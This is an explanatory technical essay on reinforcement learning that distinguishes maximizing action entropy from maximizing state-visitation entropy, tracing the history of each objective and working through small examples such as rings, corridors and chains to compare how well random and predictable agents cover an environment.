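# Action Entropy and State-Visitation Entropy as Different Objectives for an Agent

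## The two objectives and why they are confused

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, its environment changes and it receives a numerical reward. As well as seeking reward, many methods aim to keep some probability distribution spread out. Entropy is the standard measure of spread, so researchers call these methods "maximum entropy". The label covers two objectives. One spreads out the agent's choice of action in each situation it meets, and the other spreads out the agent's time across situations. An agent can do very well on one and badly on the other, but the papers that introduced them use nearly the same words for both.

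### States, policies and shares of time

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A state is the model's description of the agent's situation at one time step, such as a square of a grid or the joint angles and speeds of a robot. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

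The model also includes a reward for each step and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how fast rewards lose weight with time. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. At this γ, γ^t is also the probability that a run (one continuous stretch of interaction) is still going after t steps if it has a 10% chance of ending after each step. Such a run lasts ten steps on average.

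A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy involves no randomness. The uniform policy gives every available action the same probability in every state.

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. For probabilities p, it is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n, the maximum for n outcomes. Papers on reinforcement learning mostly use natural logarithms, which only multiplies every figure by 0.693.

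The last ingredient is the visitation distribution d, the share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

The discounted visitation distribution d(s) is the sum over times t of γ^t times the probability that the agent is in state s at time t, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the values for all states sum to 1. *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) uses this form and starts the sum at t = 0. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) starts it at t = 1, so the values sum to γ, although a matrix formula elsewhere in the paper includes the starting state. The difference is negligible when γ is close to 1, but at γ = 0.9 a tenth of the total is missing, which matters in a hand calculation. There is also an undiscounted version, in which d(s)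 is the long-run average share of time the agent spends in state s.

Readers can easily overlook that d is averaged over runs before its entropy is computed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with three states. The agent begins in a start state, moves after one step to one of two end states, and stays there. The policies that maximize the entropy of d reach each end state with probability 1/2. At γ = 0.9, d then assigns 0.1 to the start state and 0.45 to each end state. Its entropy is 1.37 bits, the maximum for this environment, even though each run visits only one end state.

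### The two formulas

The action objective adds up, over the run, the entropy of the policy's choice at each state the agent meets:

E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t H(π(·|s_t)) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Grouping the terms by state instead of by time turns this sum into

1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d(s) H(π(·|s)) = H(A|S) / (1 − γ)

The action entropy, H(A|S), is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, averaged over visited states. It is a conditional entropy, meaning the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. The discounted sum of these entropies is 1/(1 − γ) times the average, or ten times the average at γ = 0.9. Since this factor is constant, any policy that maximizes the discounted sum also maximizes H(A|S).

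The visitation distribution enters this formula only as a set of weights. If every state offers the same number of actions, |A|, the entropy of the choice in each state is at most log |A|. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this bound to limit how much reward an agent can lose by pursuing the bonus. The uniform policy reaches the maximum in every state, so it maximizes H(A|S) whatever the weights are. When there is no reward, one can therefore find the best policy for H(A|S) without knowing where the actions lead.

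The state objective is

H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log d(s)

which is the state-visitation entropy, also written H(S). Here d is the thing measured. The policy matters only through where it takes the agent, and the ceiling is the logarithm of the number of states, which the agent reaches by dividing its time equally among them, if the environment permits that at all.

Each term of the action objective depends on the policy at one state. The matching term in H(d), −log d(s), is large for states the agent seldom visits and changes with the agent's overall policy. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) accordingly describes a reward derived from the visitation distribution.

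### How the two add up

A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. An agent starts in room 1 of four rooms arranged in a ring, with γ = 0.9. In each room it has five actions: going through a door to the next room clockwise, or pressing one of four buttons that do nothing.

An agent that always takes the door has an action entropy of 0, since every choice is certain. It spends 29%, 26%, 24% and 21% of its discounted time in the four rooms, so its state-visitation entropy is 1.99 bits out of a possible 2. An agent that presses a random button at every step and never takes the door has an action entropy of 2 bits and a state-visitation entropy of 0.

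The chain rule of information theory ties these numbers together. The share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a is d(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the entropy of this joint distribution splits in two:

H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A|S)

The joint entropy is 1.99 + 0 bits for the walker and 0 + 2 bits for the button-presser. These totals are nearly equal, so joint entropy alone doesn't distinguish an agent that tours the building from one that never leaves its first room.

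The chain rule does not force a trade-off, however. In the same ring, the uniform policy has an action entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum, and a state-visitation entropy of 1.84 bits. It spends time on the buttons but still travels around the ring. In this environment, maximizing action entropy also achieves most of the state entropy, though less than the fully predictable walker achieves. How much it achieves depends on the environment and cannot be determined from the chain rule alone.

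The mathematical literature distinguishes the two terms more carefully than the rest of the field does. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) present the joint entropy and the conditional entropy as alternative terms to add to the reward, and write the conditional entropy as the policy's entropy weighted by the state distribution. The joint entropy minus the conditional entropy is H(S). They work with long-run averages and note that the theory carries over to discounted visits. They also show that the conditional term leads to equations closely resembling the Bellman optimality equations, the standard recursion for the value of a state, so an agent can pursue action entropy with modest changes to ordinary algorithms. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also identifies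 the usual entropy bonus as a conditional entropy in the discounted case.

### Where the action objective comes from

The action bonus is the older of the two, and it was not originally meant for covering an environment. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for the best points of several mathematical functions using variants of REINFORCE, an algorithm that shifts probability towards choices that have earned high reward. One variant included an entropy-maximization strategy, and it did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks. The problems were "non-associative", meaning that the learner receives no input on which to base its choices. In effect there was only one state, so the only entropy the strategy could raise was that of the choice.

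Bolland and colleagues trace the practice of adding policy entropy to the reward back to Williams and Peng, and the later label "maximum entropy" to work by Ziebart and by Toussaint in 2008 and 2009. The 2008 work concerned imitation, for example inferring which rewards would explain a driver's route. Many different patterns of behavior fit the same observations, so Ziebart et al., in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the principle of maximum entropy to choose one probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. They applied it to navigation and driving.

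That approach runs into difficulty when the environment itself is random, because a person who is deciding now cannot take account of events that have not yet happened. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore replaced the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions with a causal one:

H(A^T‖S^T) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1…S_t, A_1…A_{t−1})

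Causal entropy sums the uncertainty in each action given the states so far and the earlier actions. If the policy is stationary, each term is the average of H(π(·|s_t)), so causal entropy is the action objective without a discount. It does not include the randomness of the environment.

The purpose was still prediction. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the resulting distribution minimizes the predictor's worst-case loss. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving. Prediction does not require an agent that seeks out new places, and a good model of a taxi driver should not do so.

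Soft actor-critic moved the same formula into mainstream robot learning. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trained agents for continuous control tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk, with the objective

J(π) = Σ_t E[ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

The temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. As α goes to 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one of maximizing reward. The paper argues that the entropy bonus encourages the policy to explore more widely while still abandoning clearly unpromising options. The bonus also lets the policy keep several near-optimal ways of behaving, giving equal probability to actions that look equally good. Earlier work had reported better exploration, and the paper's own experiments showed faster learning than methods without the entropy term.

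Haarnoja and colleagues explain in an appendix that implementations of this kind, when they use a discount factor, typically discount the rewards but not the distribution of states. The weights on the states are then closer to plain visit frequencies than to the discounted d, which matters when comparing a trained agent with the formulas above.

### Where the state objective comes from

The state objective starts from a different question, namely what an agent can usefully learn in an environment that offers no reward. Hazan and colleagues proposed that it learn a policy whose distribution over states is as uniform as possible, which they expressed as maximizing H(d). Later papers cite their work as either 2018, for the preprint, or 2019, for the published version. Bolland and colleagues credit the paper as the first to give agents an intrinsic, task-independent motive to visit different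 states.

The preprint's theory covers any smooth concave function of the visitation frequencies, with H(d) as the leading example. For instance, the designer can ask the agent to match a chosen target distribution over states instead of the uniform one. The accompanying algorithm builds a mixture of policies by repeatedly rewarding the states that the current mixture rarely visits. It does not use the entropy of the action choice.

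### One name and one verb for both

Hazan and colleagues call a policy that maximizes H(d) the "max-ent policy". In the soft actor-critic paper, a maximum entropy policy is one that maximizes reward plus action entropy. Usage still differed in 2026. Kulkarni applies "maximum entropy exploration" to the long-run visitation distribution, while Taricco's review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines maximum-entropy reinforcement learning by the action formula. Bolland and colleagues use the term for the whole family of objectives. You therefore cannot tell from the name alone which distribution an agent is spreading out.

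The verb "explore" is equally ambiguous. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the action bonus as a means "to encourage exploration", so that the policy does not put nearly all its probability on a few actions before it has tried enough of the alternatives. Exploring in that sense means trying actions, whereas for Kulkarni it means uniform long-run coverage of the state space. The soft actor-critic paper's phrase "explore more widely" could be read either way. Read alongside the formula, it is a claim about actions, because the bonus rewards varied actions. A reader who pictures a robot roaming through a building will take it as a claim about states. That claim may well also be true in environments where varied actions lead to varied places, but the paper supports the phrase with an observation about learning speed, which measures reward and not where the agent has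 been.

A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), introduces a method that tunes the temperature automatically so that "the expected entropy over the visited states" matches a target. This phrase refers to H(A|S), the policy's entropy averaged over the visited states, but on a quick reading it could be mistaken for H(d).

Researchers have described the gap between the two objectives in two ways. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, call action entropy "a proxy of the desired state entropy", and this proxy fails when, for example, several actions lead to the same next state. On this view, researchers wanted state entropy but used action entropy because it is easier to compute. Bolland and colleagues are more critical, writing that the action objective "neglects the influences of the policy on the visited states".

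Judging by the formula, the harsher description is more accurate, though slightly overstated. The weights d(s) depend on the policy, so if some states offer more actions than others, or let the agent act randomly while losing less reward, an agent that maximizes the discounted sum will steer towards them. It is rewarded for the entropy of its action choices on each visit, with nothing extra for reaching a state for the first time. The proxy reading needs a separate argument that random actions take the agent to many different states in the given environment, and the history gives little reason to think that the inventors of the bonus had such an argument in mind. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (Islam, Ahmed and Precup, 2019) points out that the bonus produces a random walk where rewards are sparse.

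### Reading a formula

The same literature uses two more entropies. One is transition entropy, H(S'|S), the entropy of the next state given the current one under the policy. Baram and colleagues propose it as a short-sighted substitute for state entropy. An agent can estimate it from single steps, and buttons that do nothing don't affect it. That is an improvement over action entropy, but transition entropy still doesn't measure coverage. The walker in the ring visits all four rooms with a transition entropy of 0, because each next room is certain.

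Path entropy is the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions. It is the sum of the uncertainty in the starting state, in the policy's actions at each step and in the environment's transitions at each step. Taricco warns that the various entropies are related but not interchangeable, yet lists path entropy and causal entropy in a single row. The two differ by the uncertainty in the starting state and the environment's transitions. They are equal only when the start is fixed and the environment is deterministic, in which case path entropy is the sum of action entropy over time.

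An agent can therefore have highly diverse paths without going anywhere. The button-presser adds 2 bits of path entropy at every step without leaving room 1. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) makes the relation between paths and visitation exact by defining the visitation distribution at each step as a marginal of the distribution over paths. This marginal keeps the state and action at that step and discards the rest of the sequence.

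The quickest way to identify an entropy in a paper is to look at the probability inside the logarithm. The formula measures the spread of that probability, and any factor in front of the logarithm, including d(s), only sets the weights. The last column of the table gives each entropy in bits for the ring of four rooms at γ = 0.9, for the agent that always takes the door, the agent that only presses buttons, and the uniform policy. Path entropy is given per step because it grows with the length of the run.

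| Entropy | Formula | Distribution it measures | Door / buttons / uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, H(A∣S) | −Σ d(s) π(a∣s) log π(a∣s) | The policy's choice of action in a state, averaged over visited states | 0 / 2 / 2.32 |
| State-visitation, H(S) or H(d) | −Σ d(s) log d(s) | The share of time spent in each state | 1.99 / 0 / 1.84 |
| Joint state-action, H(S,A) | −Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a) | The share of time spent on each pair of state and action | 1.99 / 2 / 4.16 |
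| Transition, H(S'∣S) | −Σ d(s) P(s'∣s,π) log P(s'∣s,π) | The next state given the current one, averaged over visited states | 0 / 0 / 0.72 |
| Path | −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), with τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) | The whole sequence of states and actions | 0 / 2 / 2.32 |

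## Checking whether random actions reach all the states

If a paper's formula shows that its agent maximizes action entropy, the next step is to check whether this will take the agent to all the states. With no reward and the same number of actions in every state, the uniform policy maximizes action entropy, so the question is how well an agent covers its environment by acting completely at random. In some environments no policy spreads its time more evenly across the states, but in others a random agent needs a million steps to reach a state 19 steps away. The examples below are small enough to work out by hand, and their shares of time are long-run averages except where a discount factor appears.

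### Actions that lead to the same place

The simplest problem with random actions is that several of them may do the same thing. Baram and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. The uniform policy has the maximum action entropy, log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. It reaches the shared state with probability 2/3 and the other state with probability 1/3, so the next-state entropy is 0.918 bits, below the maximum of 1 bit. To reach that maximum, the agent must give probability 1/2 to the action that leads to the other state and divide the remaining 1/2 between the two equivalent actions. An equal division gives an action entropy of 1.5 bits. If the agent uses only one of the two, the action entropy falls to 1 bit, but the next-state entropy is still 1 bit.

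Two identities account for the gap. Both use the mutual information I(A;S'|S), which is the amount by which seeing the next state reduces uncertainty about the action, on average, when the current state is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state:

I(A;S'|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,S') = H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,A)

Rearranging gives

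H(A|S) = I(A;S'|S) + H(A|S,S')

H(S'|S) = I(A;S'|S) + H(S'|S,A)

The extra term in the first line, H(A|S,S'), is the redundancy: the uncertainty about which action the agent took that remains after one has seen where it went. The extra term in the second line, H(S'|S,A), is the environmental noise: the uncertainty about where the agent will go that remains once its action is known. The mutual information they share is the part of the agent's randomness that makes a difference to where it ends up. (Its largest value over all ways of choosing the action is the agent's one-step empowerment.)

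In the example, someone who sees the agent arrive in the shared state cannot tell which of two equally likely actions it took, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens two times in three, so the redundancy is 0.667 bits, and 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918. There is no noise. In general,

transition entropy = action entropy − redundancy + noise

The two entropies are equal when redundancy and noise are both zero. Baram and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments in which no two actions lead to the same next state.

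Baram and colleagues use "action redundancy" for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-state distribution after a given action and the next-state distribution under the policy as a whole. Averaged over the policy's actions, this divergence is the mutual information between action and next state, so it is large when actions are *not* redundant. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) repeats the definition but wrongly says that an agent can avoid redundant actions by minimizing the divergence. The agent should instead minimize the overlap between actions, which Baram and colleagues measure separately in the deterministic case as the total probability the policy gives to other actions with the same result.

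Redundancy is also fairly easy to estimate by training a model to guess the action from the states before and after it. The uncertainty left in its guesses is H(A|S,S'). Baram and colleagues train such a model on recorded steps, and argue that this model is much easier to learn than one that predicts the next state when states far outnumber actions.

Ordinary environments can have many redundant actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this redundancy in eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates its levels by algorithm. Every game offers 15 actions. Keshari copied the game at 400 states per game, tried each action from the identical state, and compared the image, the reward and whether the episode ended over that step and four idle ones. The 15 actions had between 4 and 11 distinct effects, depending on the game. In trained agents,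 between 32% and 66% of the policy's entropy came from the choice among actions with identical effects. In fruitbot, the agents' action entropy was about 3.0 bits, but only about 1.0 bit remained after merging equivalent actions. A uniform policy in fruitbot steers left a fifth of the time, steers right a fifth of the time, and otherwise picks among nine actions that have only two distinct effects. The test covers only five steps, so it could miss later effects, but these seem unlikely to change the conclusion for fruitbot.

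Noise has the opposite effect, since it lets an agent reach many states without varying its actions. Suppose a building has four rooms and a button that sends whoever presses it to a random room. An agent that always presses the button has an action entropy of 0, a transition entropy of 2 bits and perfectly even coverage. The agent may not learn much from this coverage. In the three-state example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, one of the opening actions reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximizes state-visitation entropy skips this action and goes to a random end state that reveals nothing.

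Having 0.918 bits instead of 1 on each step is a small loss that can compound over many steps. Suppose an agent starts at the right-hand end of a corridor of 20 states, can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. If it chooses actions uniformly at random, it reaches the left-hand end after 380 steps on average. If it also has a second action that moves it right, choosing uniformly makes it drift back towards the start, and the average rises to 3,145,665 steps.

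With two actions, the agent takes 2 steps on average to first get one state away from the wall, 4 more to reach the next state, then 6, then 8. With the duplicate action, it takes 3, then 9, then 21, then 45, where each figure is twice the previous one plus 3. The building is the same, and the agent still has the maximum action entropy. Baram and colleagues saw the same effect in a four-room grid with many copies of one action, where soft actor-critic stayed near its starting corner.

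### A chain that sends the agent back

Removing the duplicates is not always enough. Consider a chain of 20 states with two actions. "Advance" moves the agent to the next state, and "return" sends it back to state 1. The only redundancy is at state 20, where both actions lead to state 1.

The uniform policy is the only one that reaches the maximum action entropy of 1 bit. To get to state 20 it has to advance 19 times in a row, which is the same problem as tossing 19 heads in a row with a fair coin. Let E_k be the expected number of steps needed for k advances in a row. The agent first needs k − 1 in a row, then takes one more step, and half the time this step sends it back to the beginning:

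E_k = E_{k−1} + 1 + ½ E_k, so E_k = 2E_{k−1} + 2

Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or 2^(k+1) − 2. For k = 19, it is 1,048,574 steps. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists these numbers under A000918, with the coin-tossing interpretation.

The uniform policy spends half its time in state 1, a quarter in state 2, an eighth in state 3, and about one step in a million in state 20. The entropy of this distribution is about 2.0 bits. An agent that always advances spends 5% of its time in every state, so its state-visitation entropy is the maximum, log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. It reaches the end in 19 steps with an action entropy of 0. Discounting makes little difference. At γ = 0.9, the uniform policy has 1.8 bits of state entropy and the agent that always advances has 4.1.

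Transition entropy does not reveal the problem. Under the uniform policy, the agent is nearly always in a state whose two actions lead to different places, so its transition entropy is within a millionth of a bit of the 1-bit maximum. Maximizing transition entropy instead of action entropy would fix the corridor with the duplicate action, but in this chain it would produce almost exactly the uniform policy, which fails.

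The agent can keep some randomness and still reach the end quickly. If it advances with probability 0.9 and returns with probability 0.1, its action entropy is 0.47 bits and its state entropy is 4.08 bits. Reducing action entropy by about half a bit lowers the average number of steps needed to reach the end from a million to 64. However, the agent has to know which of the two actions to favour, and it cannot learn this from the action objective.

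Chains like this are the standard cautionary example in exploration theory. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) traces the result to Whitehead (1991), who showed that for Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, a common learning method, the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the distance to the goal. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest and otherwise picks one at random. A textbook treatment, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), uses a version it calls the combination lock, in which a wrong action ends the run and only the last state holds a reward.

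*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) gives the probability for this version. An agent that has never seen a reward has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it acts uniformly, and each attempt reaches state N with probability 2^−(N−1). For 20 states, that is one attempt in 524,288. An average attempt lasts very close to two steps, so the expected total is again 1,048,574 steps. A soft actor-critic agent faces much the same problem if the only reward is at the end of the chain.

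*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if every state can be reached from every other, the uniform policy reaches every state in finite expected time. The uniform policy gives every action some probability, so it can follow any route that another policy could. A claim that an entropy-maximizing agent "eventually visits every state" can therefore be true but useless, because what matters is how long the agent takes. In a building with one-way doors, the agent isn't even guaranteed to reach every state eventually.

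### A ring, and the difference between evenness and speed

The uniform policy does badly on the chain because it divides its time unevenly and is slow to reach all the states. On a ring, it divides its time evenly but is still slow. Suppose 100 states form a circle, with one action that moves the agent clockwise and one that moves it counterclockwise. In the long run, the uniform policy and steady clockwise rotation both spend 1% of their time in each state, so both have the maximum state-visitation entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. But the rotating agent has visited every state after 99 steps, while the uniform one takes 4,950 on average.

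Idnani (2026), in *Last-Coverage Probabilities of Random Walks on Cycle Graphs*, gives the uniform policy's cover time on a ring of n states as n(n − 1)/2. *The Cover Time of Random Walks on Graphs* (2012) derives this by adding up the expected waits between discoveries of new states. The visited states always form an unbroken arc, and just after a discovery the agent is at one end of it. If the arc contains r states, the next new state is either one step ahead of the agent or r steps behind it. For a fair random walk between two targets, the expected time to reach either one is the product of the distances to them, which here is 1 × r. The expected waits are therefore 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1, which add up to n(n − 1)/2.

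The uniform agent is slow because it keeps returning to states it has already visited. By the time the rotating agent has finished its tour, the uniform agent has typically seen about 15 states, and it needs 1,225 steps on average to see 50. However, each of the other 99 states is equally likely to be the last one it reaches, including the two right next to the start, a classical result that Idnani recovers.

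Long-run state entropy therefore does not measure speed, so reporting it does not show that an agent covers the environment quickly. The discounted version partly reflects speed because it gives more weight to early steps. At γ = 0.9, the rotating agent has 4.69 bits of state entropy and the uniform agent has 3.52. When an agent has a limited number of steps, the discounted figure is more useful, as long as the discount roughly matches that number.

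A duplicate action that slows exploration in the corridor can speed it up on the ring. If the ring has a second clockwise action, the uniform policy goes clockwise with probability 2/3. The long-run shares remain equal, because each state still gains as much probability from its neighbours as it loses to them. But the agent now drifts clockwise at an average of one state every three steps, and it covers the ring in about 294 steps instead of 4,950. The duplicate action lowers transition entropy from 1 bit to 0.918 and makes coverage about 17 times faster. In the corridor, the same duplicate made the journey to the far end more than 8,000 times slower. Redundancy is 0.667 bits in both cases, so predicting whether it will slow exploration also requires knowing where the drift leads.

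### A walker that keeps its direction

An agent can speed up coverage without favouring one direction over the other. For example, a walker on an endless line might repeat its last direction with probability 0.9 and turn around with probability 0.1. Each choice then has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a walker that tosses a fair coin at every step. In the long run both walkers go left and right equally often, but the persistent one gets about three times as far.

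The factor of three comes from the correlation between steps. Count a step to the right as +1 and a step to the left as −1. Neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and steps k apart have a correlation of 0.8^k. Over n steps, the average squared distance from the start is then approximately

n × (1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …)) = n × (1 + 8) = 9n

The fair walker's average squared distance is n, so its typical distance is √n, compared with 3√n for the other walker. After 100 steps, the exact distances are 10 and 29. The second is below the formula's 30 because the correlations have had slightly less time to build up than the formula assumes.

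The persistent walker's action entropy depends on what counts as the state. Its rule uses the previous direction, so it is not a stationary policy if the state is only the position. If we tabulated its actions by position alone, we would find each direction half the time and calculate an action entropy of 1 bit, the same as for the fair walker. The figure of 0.47 bits takes the previous direction into account, as causal entropy does. We can also add the direction to the state, which makes the policy stationary and doubles the number of states.

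The persistent walker's cover time on the ring also has a simple formula. If k is the probability of continuing divided by the probability of turning (9 here), a walker that has seen r states takes (r + k − 1)/k steps on average to reach a new one. For k = 1 this is r, as before. The table compares five agents on the ring of 100 states. For the two persistent walkers, the state entropy counts positions only.

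| How the agent chooses its direction | Action entropy (bits) | Long-run state entropy (bits) | Expected steps to visit every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 0 | 6.64 | 99 |
| Uniformly among two clockwise actions and one counterclockwise | 1.58 | 6.64 | 294 |
| Repeats the last direction with probability 0.9 | 0.47 | 6.64 | 638 |
| Uniformly between clockwise and counterclockwise | 1 | 6.64 | 4,950 |
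| Repeats the last direction with probability 0.1 | 0.47 | 6.64 | 43,758 |

The last agent mostly undoes its previous move, so it shuffles back and forth. It has exactly the same action entropy as the agent that mostly keeps going, because undoing a move is as predictable as continuing it when the agent does either equally reliably. But it takes almost 70 times as long.

### When the two objectives pick the same policy

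Maximizing action entropy also gives the most even long-run coverage in environments where the uniform policy's transition matrix is doubly stochastic. Each entry P(s,s') of this matrix is the probability that the uniform policy moves the agent from state s to state s' in one step. For each s, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s', because the agent has to go somewhere. The matrix is doubly stochastic if, for each s', the probabilities of moving into s' from every state, including s' itself, also add up to 1.

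Suppose one agent starts in each state and each takes one random step. If the expected number of agents in every state is still one, the transition matrix is doubly stochastic, so an even distribution over states stays even from one step to the next. If random actions can also take the agent from any state to any other, the even distribution is the only one that stays unchanged, and the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state converges to 1/|S|. The uniform policy then has the maximum state entropy, log |S|. If every state offers the same number of actions, it also has the maximum action entropy.

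The ring passes this test with or without the duplicate action, and so does the ring of four rooms with four useless buttons. The uniform policy's entropy there was 1.84 bits rather than 2 only because of the discount. The plain corridor also passes, but it fails with a duplicate action, because an expected 4/3 agents then end up against the right-hand wall and only 2/3 against the left-hand one. The 20-state chain fails too, with an expected 10.5 agents in state 1 and 0.5 in every other state.

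*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) studies an objective that weights both entropies separately. In an environment that passes the test and offers no reward, the weights make no difference, because the uniform policy maximizes both terms. On the chain, the agent's behavior depends on the weights.

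Many environments narrowly miss this condition. Suppose the states are points on an undirected graph, whose connections all work both ways, and each action moves the agent to one neighbour. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) explains that the uniform policy then visits each state in proportion to its number of neighbours. Visits are even only if every state has the same number of neighbours, so an environment with crossroads and dead ends gets more visits at the crossroads.

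On a 3 × 3 grid the effect is mild. Corners have two neighbours, edge squares three and the centre four. Under the uniform policy, the agent's time in each square is proportional to its number of neighbours, so it spends 2/24 of its time in each corner and 4/24 in the centre, for a state entropy of 3.13 bits. No policy can reach log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, because the agent alternates between the four edge squares and the other five, and so spends half its time in each group. The maximum is 3.16 bits, which the agent reaches by moving to the centre one time in five whenever it is on an edge square.

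Suppose instead that the agent has four actions in every square and stays put when it walks into a wall. The transition matrix is then doubly stochastic, and the uniform policy reaches the full 3.17 bits of state-visitation entropy. It therefore helps to check whether walls in a grid environment remove actions or only block them.

Where walls remove actions, the uniform policy does not maximize action entropy. Burda and colleagues point out that choosing neighbours with equal probability maximizes entropy only for each step separately. Their maximal entropy random walk instead maximizes entropy over the whole path, by making all paths of a given length between two given points equally probable. On the 3 × 3 grid, it raises action entropy from 1.46 to 1.5 bits by spending a quarter of its time in the centre, where there are the most choices. State entropy drops to 3.0 bits, so the two objectives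 conflict slightly on this grid.

An agent taking random actions can spend equal time in every state in the long run and still be slow to reach them all, as the ring shows. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, looked for conditions under which random actions cover an environment in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. Their bound depends on the smallest long-run share of time the agent spends in any state and on the narrowest bottleneck between groups of states. They measure a bottleneck by dividing the flow of probability out of a group by the share of time the agent spends inside the group or outside it, whichever is smaller.

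The chain has no significant bottleneck (the ratio is 0.5), but its smallest share is about one in a million. On the ring, every share is 1%, but the ratio is only 0.02 because an agent inside a half-circle can leave only at its two ends. The bound is useful for separating polynomial from exponential cases, but not for predicting actual times. For the ring of 100 states, it allows about 11 billion steps for trying every action in every state, while visiting all the states takes 4,950.

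Liu and Brunskill also give a condition that one can check without computing anything. Actions are "locally symmetric" if, for any two states, the actions leading from one to the other pair one to one with actions that lead back with the same probabilities. Random actions then amount to a random walk on an undirected graph, and no state's share can become exponentially small. Common test environments, including grid worlds, a four-room building and a simulated taxi, satisfy this condition, some after slight changes. The chain violates it badly, since one action undoes up to 19 others. The chain also shows that short distances between states don't help by themselves, since a planned route gets from any of its states to any other in at most 19 steps.

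This partly explains a puzzle that *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) describes. In theory, random exploration can take exponentially long in the worst case, yet practical systems often rely on it and do well. Liu and Brunskill argue that the Atari game Pong is approximately locally symmetric, because for any angle of the ball there is a paddle position that brings back an earlier angle. They ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the screen, so the argument is suggestive at best. They count Montezuma's Revenge, long known to be hard for simple exploration, among the "trapdoor" environments that resemble the chain. Good results for random actions on a game like Pong are therefore weak evidence about how they will do in an environment where one wrong move can undo a long series of right ones.

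## Checking whether full coverage needs random actions

Random actions can cover an environment very slowly, and even coverage doesn't always require them. On the ring, an agent that always moves clockwise divides its time evenly among the states. In some other environments, any stationary policy that never randomizes leaves out some states, so the agent must either randomize or remember where it has been. Which works better depends on whether coverage has to be even within each run or only on average over many runs.

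### How a predictable agent spreads its time

Suppose someone stops a run at a random moment, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, and looks at where the agent is. Call the moment T and the state S. The distribution of S is the visitation distribution d, and the chain rule splits its entropy in two:

H(d) = H(S|T) + I(S;T), where H(S|T) = Σ_{t≥0} (1 − γ) γ^t H(S_t)

H(S|T) is the uncertainty about the agent's state when the step is known, averaged over steps. I(S;T), the mutual information between state and step, is how much knowing the step reduces uncertainty about the state.

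If the start state is fixed and both the environment and the policy are deterministic, the step number determines the state. Every H(S_t) is then zero, so H(d) = I(S;T), and the agent's coverage comes entirely from being in different states at different times.

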